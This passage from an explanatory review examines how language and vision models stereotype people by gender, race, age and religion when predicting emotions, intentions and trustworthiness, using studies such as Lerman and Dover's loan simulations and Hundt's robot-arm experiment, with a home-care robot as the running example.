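None of these experiments repeats Jones and Harris's test with assigned essays. A version for household robots would describe Ruth refusing help on narrow stairs in one prompt and on wide stairs in another, then ask each time for the probability that she would accept help in the kitchen. The refusal on narrow stairs is weaker evidence about her general wishes, so it should lower that probability by less. Repeating the test with Ruth's age changed to 31 would show whether the width of the stairs affects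 the model's answer more when the person is young.

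## Predictions of emotion and intention

A robot that predicts Ruth will pick up the laundry basket can check its prediction a minute later, but it may never find out whether she was annoyed, or whether she put a hand on its arm to steady herself or to push it away. Researchers can't observe feelings and intentions directly either, so some compare predictions with people's reports about themselves, and others compare them with the judgments of onlookers. Some make no such comparison and only run counterfactual tests.

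### Naming a feeling from an event

In emotion attribution, a model receives a description of an event and a person, and predicts what that person would feel. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on this task: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, all now obsolete. The events came from the ISEAR survey, in which about 3,000 people from 37 countries described occasions when they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame, such as a serious argument with someone dear to them. For each of 7,586 events, the researchers told the model to take the role of a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion it would feel.

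Together, the five models predicted anger 13,173 times for men and 7,042 times for women, and sadness 6,886 times for men and 10,635 times for women. When a model predicted anger for a man, it also predicted anger for a woman in the same situation 53% of the time. Otherwise, it often predicted sadness, fear or hurt for the woman. Llama 2 70B had one of the largest gaps, predicting anger 3,270 times for men and 645 times for women, while Mistral's predictions differed least by gender.

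To find out whether the answers were wrong, the researchers compared those of Llama 2 13B with the emotions that people had reported. They used two measures. Recall is the share of real cases that the model finds, and precision is the share of its guesses that are right. Dividing one by the other shows how often the model guesses an emotion relative to how often it occurs:

recall / precision = (hits / real cases) / (hits / guesses) = guesses / real cases.

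| Emotion | Gender in the prompt | Recall | Precision | Guesses per real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Woman | 0.98 | 0.46 | 2.13 |
| Sadness | Man | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Anger | Woman | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Anger | Man | 0.93 | 0.51 | 1.82 |

The model identified nearly all cases of sadness in women, but only because it predicted sadness more than twice as often as it occurred. More than half of those predictions were wrong. It also missed half of the cases of anger in women. A robot relying on this model would often try to comfort a woman who was angry with it.

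Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models reflect stereotypes rather than men's and women's actual experience. The errors are real, but ISEAR is not enough to fully establish their cause. The survey asked everyone about the same seven emotions, so it doesn't record how often men and women feel each of them in ordinary life. If women really were sad more often than men, a model with an accurate prior would also predict sadness too often for women in this survey. The prior would have to be very strong, though, because each description also contains evidence about the emotion.

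### Newer models

The 2024 prompts told a model to be a man or a woman, whereas a robot has to judge someone else. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgements more directly. It used male and female versions of 1,000 captions describing people in photographs, including where they were and what they were doing. Six models, including GPT-5 mini, picked each person's likely emotions from a list of 26. None chose anger or sadness significantly more often for either gender.

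Herbert and colleagues conclude that most of the models are biased on at least one emotion, but their results don't support this. Only three of the six models showed any significant difference, and there were four such differences in about 155 comparisons, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance. But the test could easily have missed real differences, because it compared totals over all the captions, and opposite shifts in different scenes could cancel out.

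The same researchers showed how easily training can change these predictions. They trained one copy of a model on 200 captions about women and another on 200 captions about men, then gave both copies 1,000 captions that didn't mention gender. The copy trained on captions about women predicted suffering 79 times, compared with 20 for the other copy. It predicted unease 76 times, compared with 188. The two training sets described different scenes as well as different genders, so gender may explain only part of the difference in predictions.

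Race had a more consistent effect than gender in a test of four newer models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano). In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) gave the models 600 news headlines with instructions such as "Pretend you are 25-year-old Black male". The personas combined three races, two genders and two ages. The models rated their reaction on six three-point scales, such as angry, neutral or calm. The researchers ran every prompt six times with the options in a different order, and kept a rating only if at least four runs agreed.

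In 82 of the 84 statistically significant comparisons, the models attributed more negative feelings to Black personas than to White ones. The gap was almost the same on headlines that had nothing to do with race, so headlines about racism or policing, which might well trouble a Black reader more, do not seem to explain it. On the headlines unrelated to race, the median odds ratio was 0.59, which means that if a White persona had an even chance of a rating above some point on the scale, a Black persona would have a chance of about 37%.

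AlDahoul and colleagues also showed the models each headline with a label stating whether it was true. In a version of the test without personas, three of the four models generally gave much more positive emotion ratings when a headline was labelled false. For GPT-5.4 mini, the false label widened the gap between Black and White personas on five of the six scales. For Claude, the gap narrowed or reversed.

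The results for gender don't match the 2024 pattern. For unlabelled false headlines, GPT-5.4 mini portrayed women as angrier, more fearful and less happy than men. For unlabelled true headlines, Nemotron portrayed women as less angry than men. Age had mixed effects too. After learning that a headline was true, GPT-5.4 mini and Nemotron gave 60-year-olds calmer and more confident reactions than 25-year-olds, while Llama rated the older personas more negatively.

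Newer models don't consistently show the "angry men, sad women" pattern, but all four that AlDahoul and colleagues tested show the racial difference. Those four models were small and cheap, though, and no people rated the headlines, so the test can't show how far the models' answers differ from the reactions of real Black and White readers.

Language models can also associate other groups with particular emotions. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write 20 scenarios for each of 135 emotion words without using the word itself. They then asked Llama 3.1 405B to name the emotion from the point of view of various kinds of people. When answering as a physically disabled person, it wrongly chose "frustration" for 26.5% of all emotions, although this was the intended answer in fewer than 1% of the scenarios.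 It tended to mislabel anger, fear and sadness as shame when answering as an Asian person, and as guilt when answering as a Hindu person.

Llama was also less accurate when it took the role of a woman, a Black person or someone with a low income. Its answer counted as accurate if it named the word GPT-4o had been asked to write about, so one model's output was used to judge the other's. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone's point of view could lead them to label a quarter of all emotions as frustration. A robot with this tendency might see Ruth's walking frame and predict that she is frustrated, whatever she is doing.

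### When nobody names the group

A model may identify one group's emotions less accurately than another's even if the input doesn't identify the group. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026) tested word-counting programs, specialised classifiers and language models on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where users tag each post with their own mood. All three made more errors on men's posts, either confusing positive and negative feelings or finding no feeling.

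Human readers also misjudged men's emotions more often than women's. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, annotators chose the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% of the time for women. Neither the annotators nor the programs were told who wrote the text. They might have guessed the writer's gender and applied a stereotype, but men may also put less of what they feel into words. In that case, men's texts provide weaker evidence of their emotions, and the errors would remain even with a perfect prior.

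The gap was widest for posts that users had tagged as excited, furious or lonely. If a program misses 20% of lonely posts by women and 30% of those by men, it will find 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 times as much loneliness among the women when both groups are equally lonely. This distortion was larger than 10% in 48% of the combinations of program and mood that Smirnov and colleagues examined. A companion robot with the same weakness would be more likely to overlook a lonely man than a lonely woman. To keep the posts private, the researchers didn't test large commercial models.

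### What a face shows

Many emotion-reading systems start with the face, but psychologists disagree about how much a face shows. According to the theory of basic emotions, associated with Paul Ekman, a few emotions each have a characteristic expression that people recognise everywhere, such as a scowl for anger. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people scowl more often than usual when angry, but are often angry without scowling and also scowl when concentrating or confused. Expressions also vary with culture and situation. The review concludes that facial movements alone don't reliably show which emotion someone feels.

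Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) defended the link between facial expressions and emotions by using a neural network to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that similar expressions occurred in similar contexts around the world. Barrett objected that the network had learned from people's judgments of faces, so it measured how viewers label expressions rather than what the people in the videos felt. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined earlier studies and found only a weak connection between emotions and the expressions predicted to accompany them. Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) disagreed, arguing that the two reliably occur together.

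Both sides accept that a face carries some information. The less it carries, the more a robot has to rely on its prior. Suppose that people scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 10% of their other moments. A scowl then triples the odds of anger. If the robot's prior for anger is 10%, the scowl raises it to 25%. If a stereotype has doubled the prior to 20%, the same scowl raises it to 43%. The gap between the two estimates grows from 10 percentage points to 18 because a scowl is too weak as evidence to override the prior. The European Union's AI Act already restricts some uses of emotion recognition, but this statistical problem arises wherever the robot works.

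Training images could be one source of such a prior. In LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned images, men are over-represented among angry and disgusted faces and women among happy ones, according to *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026). People under 30 are under-represented among angry and disgusted faces. These associations are weak overall. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that image generators also produce more male faces when asked for a negative emotion. This is only indirect evidence about how models read people, because a program that draws angry men won't necessarily mistake a calm man for an angry one.

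### One act, several intentions

The same act can serve different goals. Suppose Ruth wants either to steady herself or to push the robot away, and she puts a hand on its arm. She would do this 50% of the time if she wanted to steady herself and 40% of the time if she wanted to push the robot away. The touch is only 1.25 times as likely if she wants to steady herself, so it hardly changes the robot's estimate. A prior of 0.7 that she wants to steady herself becomes 0.74, and a prior of 0.4 becomes 0.45.

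If she leans her weight on the arm, which is 20 times as likely when she wants support as when she doesn't, the two estimates become 0.98 and 0.93. A stereotype therefore influences the prediction most when behaviour is ambiguous.

Roboticists call behaviour that reduces this ambiguity legible. In *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) call a robot's partial plan legible if it narrows down the goals that an observer has to consider. For example, if a robot holding a block might have to deliver it to its left or its right, one step to the left makes its goal clear. People rarely take such care to make their own goals clear to a robot.

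Duncan (1976) studied how race affects judgments of an ambiguous act by having White American students watch what they believed was a live discussion between two men, which ended with one man shoving the other. When a Black man shoved a White man, 75% of the students classified the shove as violent, compared with 17% when a White man shoved a Black man. The students also tended to explain the Black man's shove by his character and the White man's by the situation, so the correspondence bias was stronger for the Black man.

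Sagar and Schofield (1980) found a similar effect in 80 sixth-grade boys, half of them Black and half White. The boys saw drawings and heard descriptions of acts such as bumping into another pupil in a corridor or using his pencil without asking. They rated the same acts as meaner and more threatening when the boy responsible was Black. Both Black and White participants did this, so favouring one's own group can't explain it. A language model could learn the same shared belief from text written by either group.

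The effect may begin with how people see a face. Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003) showed White participants computer-generated faces that changed gradually from hostile to happy or the reverse. Participants with a stronger bias on a reaction-time test saw hostility last longer and appear sooner on Black faces, but not on White ones. Gender can also change how people read an expression. In a study by Condry and Condry (1976), recounted by Herbert and colleagues, people who saw an infant's emotional reaction tended to call it anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

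These experiments are old and American, and Duncan's figures measure how many students chose a category, not how probable each student thought violence was. When an act is on the border between horseplay and violence, a modest difference in belief can change many people's choice. Similarly, if a robot's planner keeps its distance once the estimated probability of hostility passes a fixed threshold, a modest difference in that estimate could change many of its decisions.

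### Ambiguous words and acts in tests of models

The closest evidence on language models concerns ambiguous words. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* that White audiences may hear "You're a fool" as an insult where many African Americans would hear friendly banter. The researchers tested models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which used many features of African American English. Only African American speakers of the dialect judged which emotions were present in that half.

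GPT-4o mini wrongly found anger 2.8 times as often, and missed joy four times as often, in the tweets with many dialect features as in the others. Among tweets without anger, SpanEmo, an older program built to detect emotions, wrongly found it in 60% of the dialect tweets and 25% of the others. The models generally agreed more with annotators who didn't speak the dialect than with those who did. Swearing also affected the models and the non-speakers more than it affected the speakers.

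The two sets of tweets in this comparison differ in content as well as dialect, so it isn't a counterfactual test like the one by Hofmann and colleagues. Only three annotators spoke the dialect, and the correct label for about a quarter of the dialect tweets rested on one person's judgment. Still, the direction of the errors matches the stereotype, and the labels came from people who could distinguish jokes from threats.

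Across the full set of 2.7 million tweets, SpanEmo also predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27). A robot on a delivery route could pick up the same pattern without seeing a face. But these tweets have no human labels, so part of the correlation could reflect real differences in what people wrote.

There is less evidence about physical acts. Herbert and colleagues' captions describe what people are doing, and the models' predictions of annoyance, disapproval and aversion didn't differ significantly between men and women. But the researchers changed only gender, and the experiments with shoves and corridors were about race. A direct equivalent of Duncan's experiment would give a model the same scene and change only the race of the man who shoves. The face-editing method that Chen, Huang and colleagues used to study salaries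 and approachability could change only the person's race in pictures of an ambiguous act.

### How well models read people at all

Verma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 can predict what an onlooker will make of a robot's actions, which a robot needs to do when it chooses how to behave. They wrote 20 situations in five settings, including a rescue operation and a shipping port, and asked GPT-4 questions such as whether an onlooker could tell where the robot was going. Its answers were close to those of 100 human participants.

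Then the researchers added a sentence stating that the onlooker couldn't see the robot. The right answer was now "can't say", which had been added to the options. GPT-4 got only one of the 20 situations right. In a similar test with video of a real robot, 75% of participants correctly chose "can't say" when the picture was too blurred to follow. The version of GPT-4 that takes images as input stated that it couldn't see the robot acting, but answered the question about the robot's goal anyway.

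Verma and colleagues conclude that the model's apparent theory of mind, its ability to work out what someone else knows and thinks, was an illusion. Their test with the hidden robot is good evidence for this. Another test is weaker evidence, because they asked GPT-4 the same questions ten times and criticised it for changing its answers after setting the randomness of its output to the maximum. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well pass the hidden-robot test. The error would be serious in a home. If a robot puts down a box behind Ruth and wrongly predicts that she saw it do so, it may also predict that she won't trip over the box.

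In Weiner and Korpan's test, Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0 scored low at naming social attributes, with 38.2% from transcripts and less with a still image. These scores may understate its ability, because only the attribute it ranked first counted. Weiner and Korpan suggest that a still image may shift the model's answers towards what is immediately visible and away from what a person intends, but they haven't yet checked which attributes it got wrong.

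In five other conversations, the model also received video, which changed its overall verdict on the robot's behaviour in two cases, once from social competence to social error. Five examples are too few to show whether video helps, but they show that the model can judge the same conversation differently depending on which of the robot's sensor data it receives.

Neither Verma's test nor Weiner and Korpan's compared groups of people, so the low scores are not evidence of stereotyping. The models may be equally inaccurate for everyone. High overall accuracy wouldn't rule out stereotyping either.

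In *ERM-MinMaxGAP*, Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately five speech models recognised seven kinds of emotion in acted English, Japanese and German dialogue, and how much accuracy differed between male and female speakers. From the voice alone, the models were right between 25% and 45% of the time. The least accurate model, Ultravox, also had the smallest gender gap, at 1.1 percentage points. Gaps also varied by language, with Voxtral's at 7.9 points in English and 1.4 in Japanese.

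Adding a transcript raised Voxtral's accuracy from 44.5% to 55.0% and reduced its gender gap from 5.2 to 1.8 points. For the audio version of GPT-4o mini, a transcript raised accuracy from 44.6% to 51.8% but widened the gap from 4.0 to 5.3 points. A robot maker who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this wider gap.

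## Predictions of trustworthiness

When Ruth tells her robot that she has taken her pills, the robot has to decide whether to rely on what she says. She may have forgotten to take them, or she may be lying because she dislikes them. A stereotype of older people as forgetful could make the robot doubt her too much, and a stereotype of them as kind and honest could make it doubt her too little.

### Competence, benevolence and integrity

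*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) tested how far language models treat people as reliable. It used Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's (1995) definition of trust as a willingness to depend on what someone else will do, even without being able to monitor them. How much one person trusts another depends partly on how trusting they are in general and partly on how trustworthy the other person seems.

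Trustworthiness has three parts. Competence is having the skills for the task, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, and integrity is keeping to principles that person accepts. Someone can have some of these and lack others. For example, a babysitter may love children and keep every promise but not know what to do when a child is choking.

These parts resemble warmth and competence, the two dimensions of stereotypes that Fiske, Cuddy, Glick and Xu found. Benevolence and integrity are both close to warmth.

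Lerman and Dover infer a language model's trust from the decisions it recommends, because a model has nothing to lose and so can't be willing to take a risk in the ordinary sense. They treat the size of a loan as a measure of trust, since a larger loan means a larger loss if the borrower turns out to be unreliable.

### Five decisions about strangers

In Lerman and Dover's five scenarios, a user asks a model about a senior manager at work, a friend who needs a loan to start a business, a friend who is founding a charity, a guide for a long and dangerous trip, or a babysitter. Each description gives the person's age (20, 40 or 60), gender and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), and includes sentences suggesting high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. These combinations give 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 versions of each scenario.

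The model first generated an opinion of the person, then a number, such as the size of the loan or the hours of babysitting. For the manager, it rated four statements about trust instead. Finally, it rated the person on 17 statements about the three parts of trustworthiness. Lerman and Dover ran every version 12 times on five models, for a total of 43,200 simulations. They also asked about 1,000 people the same questions, roughly 200 per scenario, with each person judging one description.

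They then fitted a formula to the answers:

trust = b₀ + b₁ × competence + b₂ × benevolence + b₃ × integrity + b₄ × gender + b₅ × age + b₆ × religion.

Competence, benevolence and integrity are the ratings from the last step. Each b measures how much the decision changes with one factor while the others stay the same.

The models and the people agreed on the basics. Both gave higher ratings to people whose descriptions suggested good qualities, and both usually trusted competent and honest people more. But the models reacted more strongly. On a five-point scale, they rated the competent-sounding manager 3.58 points above the incompetent-sounding one on average, compared with 1.57 points for the human participants. The formula also accounted for more of the variation in the models' decisions:

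| Scenario | Variation explained, five models | Variation explained, people |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 68–82% | 62% |
| Babysitter | 56–84% | 21% |
| Trip guide | 26–53% | 24% |
| Loan | 23–64% | 4% |
| Donation | 6–26% | 0.4% |

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models apply a more rigid version of trust than people do. Part of this difference comes from the study's design. Two hundred people will differ in what they consider a normal loan, and the formula can't explain those differences. Running one model 1,728 times is more like asking one person the same question repeatedly, a mismatch that Lerman and Dover acknowledge. The models also rated the person just after making the decision, in the same conversation, so they may have produced ratings to fit it.

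The models' ratings of the three qualities were more independent of each other than people's were. People's ratings of benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.72 to 0.87, which suggests that participants formed one overall impression of a good or bad person. The models' ratings correlated at 0.13 to 0.73. This could be an advantage in a robot, because evidence that Ruth is forgetful shouldn't lower its estimate of her honesty.

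### What the identity labels changed

The labels affected loans most. The table shows how many more or fewer dollars each model recommended when the label changed and the ratings stayed the same. "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| | Man, not woman | Aged 60, not 20 | Jewish, not Christian | Muslim, not Christian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +5,415 | +23,155 | +3,017 (n.s.) | −6,156 |
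| GPT-4o mini | +2,676 | +16,626 | +1,749 | −4,955 |
| o3-mini | +7,302 | +34,683 | +13,860 | −554 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 2 Flash | +1,912 | +10,788 | +2,619 | −275 (n.s.) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +7,684 | +14,517 | +13,094 | +925 (n.s.) |
| People | −4,270 (n.s.) | −4,174 (n.s.) | +4,518 (n.s.) | +3,746 (n.s.) |

On average, the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman, and age had a larger effect. For GPT-5, each extra point of competence added $16,524 to the recommended loan. Being 60 instead of 20 had the same effect as 1.4 extra points of competence, and being a man instead of a woman had the same effect as about a third of a point.

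These figures may leave out part of the labels' effect because the formula compares borrowers who received the same ratings. If a model also rated men as more competent and lent them more for that reason, the gender figure would not include that extra lending.

The study also doesn't show what the right loan would have been. A 60-year-old may be more likely to repay than a 20-year-old, but it has no real loans to check this against. The prompt doesn't specify the business either, so a model might recommend a larger loan for an older founder because it associates age with bigger companies, without rating the founder as more trustworthy.

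In the other scenarios, the labels usually mattered less. Donations rose by up to $1,684 for a 60-year-old. For the manager, no significant effect exceeded 0.06 points on the five-point scale. For the babysitter, the largest was about 13 minutes. For GPT-5, a babysitter being 60 had only about as much effect as a tenth of a point of competence, so the different units don't explain the contrast with loans. In the trip guide scenario, Gemini 2 Flash was the one clear exception. It recommended 17.8 fewer days with a 60-year-old guide than with a 20-year-old, and 11.7 fewer days with a man than with a woman. The user was a young woman, so the gap between male and female guides may reflect concern for her safety.

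Lerman and Dover conclude that the models have stronger and more systematic demographic biases than people. This is plausible for age, but the human sample is too small to support it for gender and religion. The human estimates in the table are often as large as the models', but they come from 201 people instead of about 1,700 simulations. Even if people's answers varied no more than a model's, the margin of error would be about √(1,728 / 201) = 2.9 times as large. A study with several thousand people might find that humans discriminate as much as the models, perhaps in other directions.

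The Google results also come from different versions of Gemini, with 1.5 Pro and 2 Flash used for loans and 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash for the manager. Google's smaller effects for the manager could therefore reflect the newer models. But OpenAI's three models were the same throughout, and they also showed much smaller effects for the manager and babysitter than for loans, so the type of decision seems to matter.

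Lerman and Dover warn that different prompt wording could change the results. Their prompts state a person's religion, which a robot would seldom be told, and tell the model to make its best guess if it doesn't know. A robot that could ask for more information might not need to guess.

### Why a favourable stereotype is also an error

When a model trusts one group too much, it can harm people in that group as well as people in others. A borrower may receive a loan they can't repay, for example, and if the lender has a fixed sum to distribute, lending more to one group leaves less for others.

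Suppose that when people of Ruth's age say they have taken their pills, they are right 80% of the time. The robot checks the pillbox whenever its estimate of this figure is below 90%. If a flattering stereotype of older people raises the estimate to 95%, the robot never checks, and it overlooks 20 missed doses in every 100 reports. With an accurate estimate of 80%, it would check every time.

A favourable result can also come from a hostile idea. The larger loans to Jewish borrowers may partly reflect the old stereotype that Jews are good with money, which antisemites have long used as an accusation. The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says* describes research suggesting that GPT-4 Turbo also makes less favourable associations with Jews. A tester who looked only at loans might conclude that models favour Jews and miss hostility in other answers.

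### What happens when the model changes

A maker may replace a robot's language model several times while the robot is in use, and can't assume that the new model has the same biases as the old one. In Lerman and Dover's results, Gemini 2 Flash recommended 17.8 fewer days with the older trip guide, but Gemini 1.5 Pro, from the same company, recommended 1.3 more. If a maker had corrected Gemini 2 Flash by adding 17.8 days for older guides and then switched to Gemini 1.5 Pro, keeping the correction would have produced a bias of about 19 days in favour of older guides.

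An average over several models would hide such differences. The direction of the bias can also change between tasks. GPT-5 recommended lending $6,156 less to a Muslim borrower than to a Christian one, but donating $113 more to a Muslim founder. A robot maker therefore needs to repeat the tests for each new model and each kind of decision. Otherwise, an update could make the robot treat someone as less trustworthy than before, although nothing about that person has changed.

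### What people see in a face

Lerman and Dover's scenarios described people's character, but a robot at the front door may have only a visitor's face to judge by. *Social Attributions from Faces* (Todorov, Olivola and colleagues, 2015) reports that people form an impression of a stranger's character after seeing a face for 34 milliseconds, and that looking for more than 200 milliseconds doesn't change it. Faces seem more trustworthy when they look happier, more feminine or older. A neutral face also seems more trustworthy if it resembles a smile.

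Average ratings of how trustworthy faces look are stable. Todorov, Oh and colleagues, in *Face evaluation*, compared two groups of people who had rated the same faces more than ten years apart, and the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.88. Between 11 regions of the world, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.96. But the faces explain less than 10% of the meaningful variation in individual judgments. Most of the rest comes from individual taste, with one person trusting a face that another distrusts.

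These findings are compatible because averaging cancels out individual tastes. If s is the share of the variation that comes from common taste, two separate groups of n people will have average ratings that correlate at about

r = ns / (ns + 1 − s).

With s at 0.1, the ratings of two individuals have a correlation of only 0.1, but the average ratings of two groups of 60 have a correlation of 0.87. A vision-language model that learned the common taste from millions of captions could therefore match the average rating well but still predict poorly whether Ruth will trust a particular visitor.

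### Whether a face predicts conduct

People can agree on these impressions and still be wrong. Researchers often test accuracy with the trust game. In the version used in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022), each player starts with 12 Swiss francs. The first player can send 10 francs to the second, which the researchers triple to 30. The second player can then return any amount, from nothing to all 30. The first player gains by sending the money only if more than 10 francs come back.

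The researchers photographed 31 second players and recorded how much they returned. Then 131 students saw the photographs and decided whom to send money to. Their decisions were unrelated to how trustworthy the second players were. Another 266 students, whom the researchers paid for accurate predictions, did no better. Showing hair and other features around the face didn't help, and the second player's gender made no difference.

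Earlier studies had found that people could predict trustworthiness from photographs with some accuracy. According to Jaeger and colleagues, Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys reported in 2013 that people were more likely to send money to players who would repay them, and several studies put accuracy at about 55%, where guessing would give 50%. But many of these studies used the same photographs, and some selected the ones that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

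Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2015) argued in *Face-ism and kernels of truth in facial inferences* that inferences from faces have some accuracy. Todorov, Funk and Olivola (2015) replied in *Response to Bonnefon et al. Limited 'kernels of truth' in facial inferences* that this accuracy is limited. In *Trustworthiness perception at zero acquaintance*, Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz (2017) urged researchers to hold claims of prejudice and claims of accuracy to the same standard.

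*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022), the best summary of the evidence, combined the results of many studies and found a correlation of 0.14 between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were. Looks therefore account for about 2% of the variation in trustworthiness, which Foo and colleagues consider too little to be useful in practice.

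Even if judgements of honesty from faces are right 55% of the time, a robot should give them little weight. Suppose that 90% of visitors are honest, and that the 55% accuracy holds for honest and dishonest people alike. An honest person then looks dishonest 45% of the time, and a dishonest person does so 55% of the time. By Bayes' rule, when a visitor looks dishonest, the odds of honesty fall from 9 to 9 × 0.45 / 0.55 = 7.4, so the probability falls from 90% to 88%. A robot that keeps the door shut because of such a face would turn away about seven honest people for every dishonest one.

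Some of the apparent accuracy comes from group membership. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues describe research in which people looked at photographs of two rival American politicians and picked the Republican correctly 56% of the time. When the politicians were of the same gender and ethnicity and less than 25 years apart in age, accuracy fell to 50.7%. People had mostly been using the fact that Republican candidates were more often older, white and male.

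People rely on faces even when they have better information. In another experiment described in the same review, participants knew that 90% of the politicians they would see belonged to one party. They could have been right 90% of the time by always naming that party, but they judged by the faces and did much worse. Like Kahneman and Tversky's participants, they gave the base rate too little weight. In an investment game, participants gave more money to partners with trustworthy-looking faces even when they could see those partners' past behaviour.

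A single photograph may not be typical of the person. When researchers showed viewers several pictures of each person, impressions varied at least as much between pictures of one person as between different people. Much of the variation in how outgoing someone seemed came from whether they were smiling. Viewers treated a passing expression as a lasting trait, much as people mistake the effect of a situation for character. A robot that judged each camera frame separately could trust Ruth's daughter when she arrives smiling and doubt her ten minutes later, when she has stopped.

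### What vision-language models do with faces

When a vision-language model judges a face, researchers need to know whether it is responding to the person's group or to something like a smile. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) addresses this with artificial faces, which allow researchers to control other differences between images. The model is CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions on the internet and represents both as lists of numbers. The researchers take descriptions of people that psychologists have already validated and measure how closely each matches a face:

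similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where a is the list for the face, b is the list for the description, and the bars denote length. If changing only the age of a face changes its similarity to a description such as "trustworthy", the model associates trust with age. The number measures an association in the model, though, and not a decision to rely on someone.

The face-swapping experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing a decision. Models chose which of two people to ask for directions, and they tended to pick women. They had to answer "A" or "B" without explaining, and the researchers removed randomness from the answers, so even a slight preference could determine the choice every time. Tests of people have a similar problem. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men did better than chance at picking the more faithful of two women from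 photographs, but showed no accuracy when they rated women one at a time. A robot at the door usually sees one visitor, so results from pairs may not apply to it.

Some newer models often refuse such questions. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave models four existing sets of questions about people in pictures, such as which person is more intelligent. GPT-5 refused between 49% and 97% of the questions, depending on the set, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused between 81% and 100%.

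A model that refuses to judge a face can still be influenced by it. Hirota and colleagues also attached a photograph as the user's own and asked for something unrelated, such as a story about an imaginary person. None of the models they checked for refusals refused this request. The characters were more often mechanics when the photograph showed a man and more often nurses when it showed a woman. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means no difference between men and women, the 20 models scored between 14 and 48 on the stories. GPT-5 scored 14.5. Even an unbiased model would score slightly above zero by chance, but chance doesn't easily explain the stereotyped occupations.

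These stories suggest that a model could refuse to say whether a visitor looks honest and still be affected by the visitor's face when the robot asks whether to open the door, although they don't measure trust. Asking the model for its reasons might expose some of this. *FairLens* (2026), a set of tests for high-stakes decisions, examines a model's reasoning as well as its outcomes, so it could detect a model that treats two people equally but justifies one of the decisions with a stereotype.

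To check whether a model's trustworthiness judgements are accurate, researchers would also need to know how the people pictured behaved, which they can't learn from artificial or edited faces. Jaeger and colleagues have 31 photographs of people whose choices in the trust game they recorded. Researchers could have a model predict how much each person returned, then compare its errors for men and women. Jaeger and colleagues keep the photographs private to protect the participants, so it is also unlikely that any model has trained on them.

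## What tests of robot decisions have found

Most experiments so far have asked a model for an opinion, a loan decision or a list of films. Fewer have tested the choices a robot has to make, such as how far to stand from someone or whom to ask for help with a heavy box.

### A simulated arm and a brown box

Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, tested a published program that controls a robot arm. The program used CLIP, the model that learned from pictures and captions, to find whatever a command described. In a simulator, the researchers placed two blocks on a table, each covered with a passport-style photograph of a different person. They gave the arm commands such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box". They ran 1.3 million trials, using 62 commands and photographs from a database of 597 people.

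The arm put blocks with men's faces in the box in about 50% of trials and blocks with women's faces in about 40%. The researchers compared each command with a neutral one about "the person block" to separate this general difference from particular stereotypes. The arm picked Black men about 10% more often when the command mentioned a criminal, and Latino men about 10% more often when it mentioned a janitor. It was less likely to pick women of any group as doctors, and more likely to pick Black and Latina women as homemakers.

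A passport photograph can't show whether someone is a doctor or a criminal, so the arm should have left both blocks alone. It did so in 33% of trials. Hundt and colleagues count these as successful refusals, and point out that a robot with its emergency stop pressed would score 100%. But they knew of no existing method that could refuse such a command outright, so the 33% is weak evidence that the program screens out such commands.

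The experiment showed that a stereotype in a trained model can affect how a robot moves, at least in simulation. It did not test a model of human behaviour, because CLIP matches words to pictures and doesn't predict what people will do or want.

### A rule that picks the likeliest words

Two years later, Hundt and three other researchers audited language models on predictions and decisions about people. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, wrote 16 short prompts for robot tasks. Into each they inserted about 80 identity labels for gender, ethnicity, nationality, religion, disability or age. (In a separate set of tests, they checked whether chatbots would approve harmful instructions to a robot.)

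They borrowed their scoring rule from SayCan, a 2022 method for controlling robots with a language model. SayCan starts with a fixed list of actions, each described in words, and picks the action with the highest value of

p(words | prompt) × p(success | words, situation).

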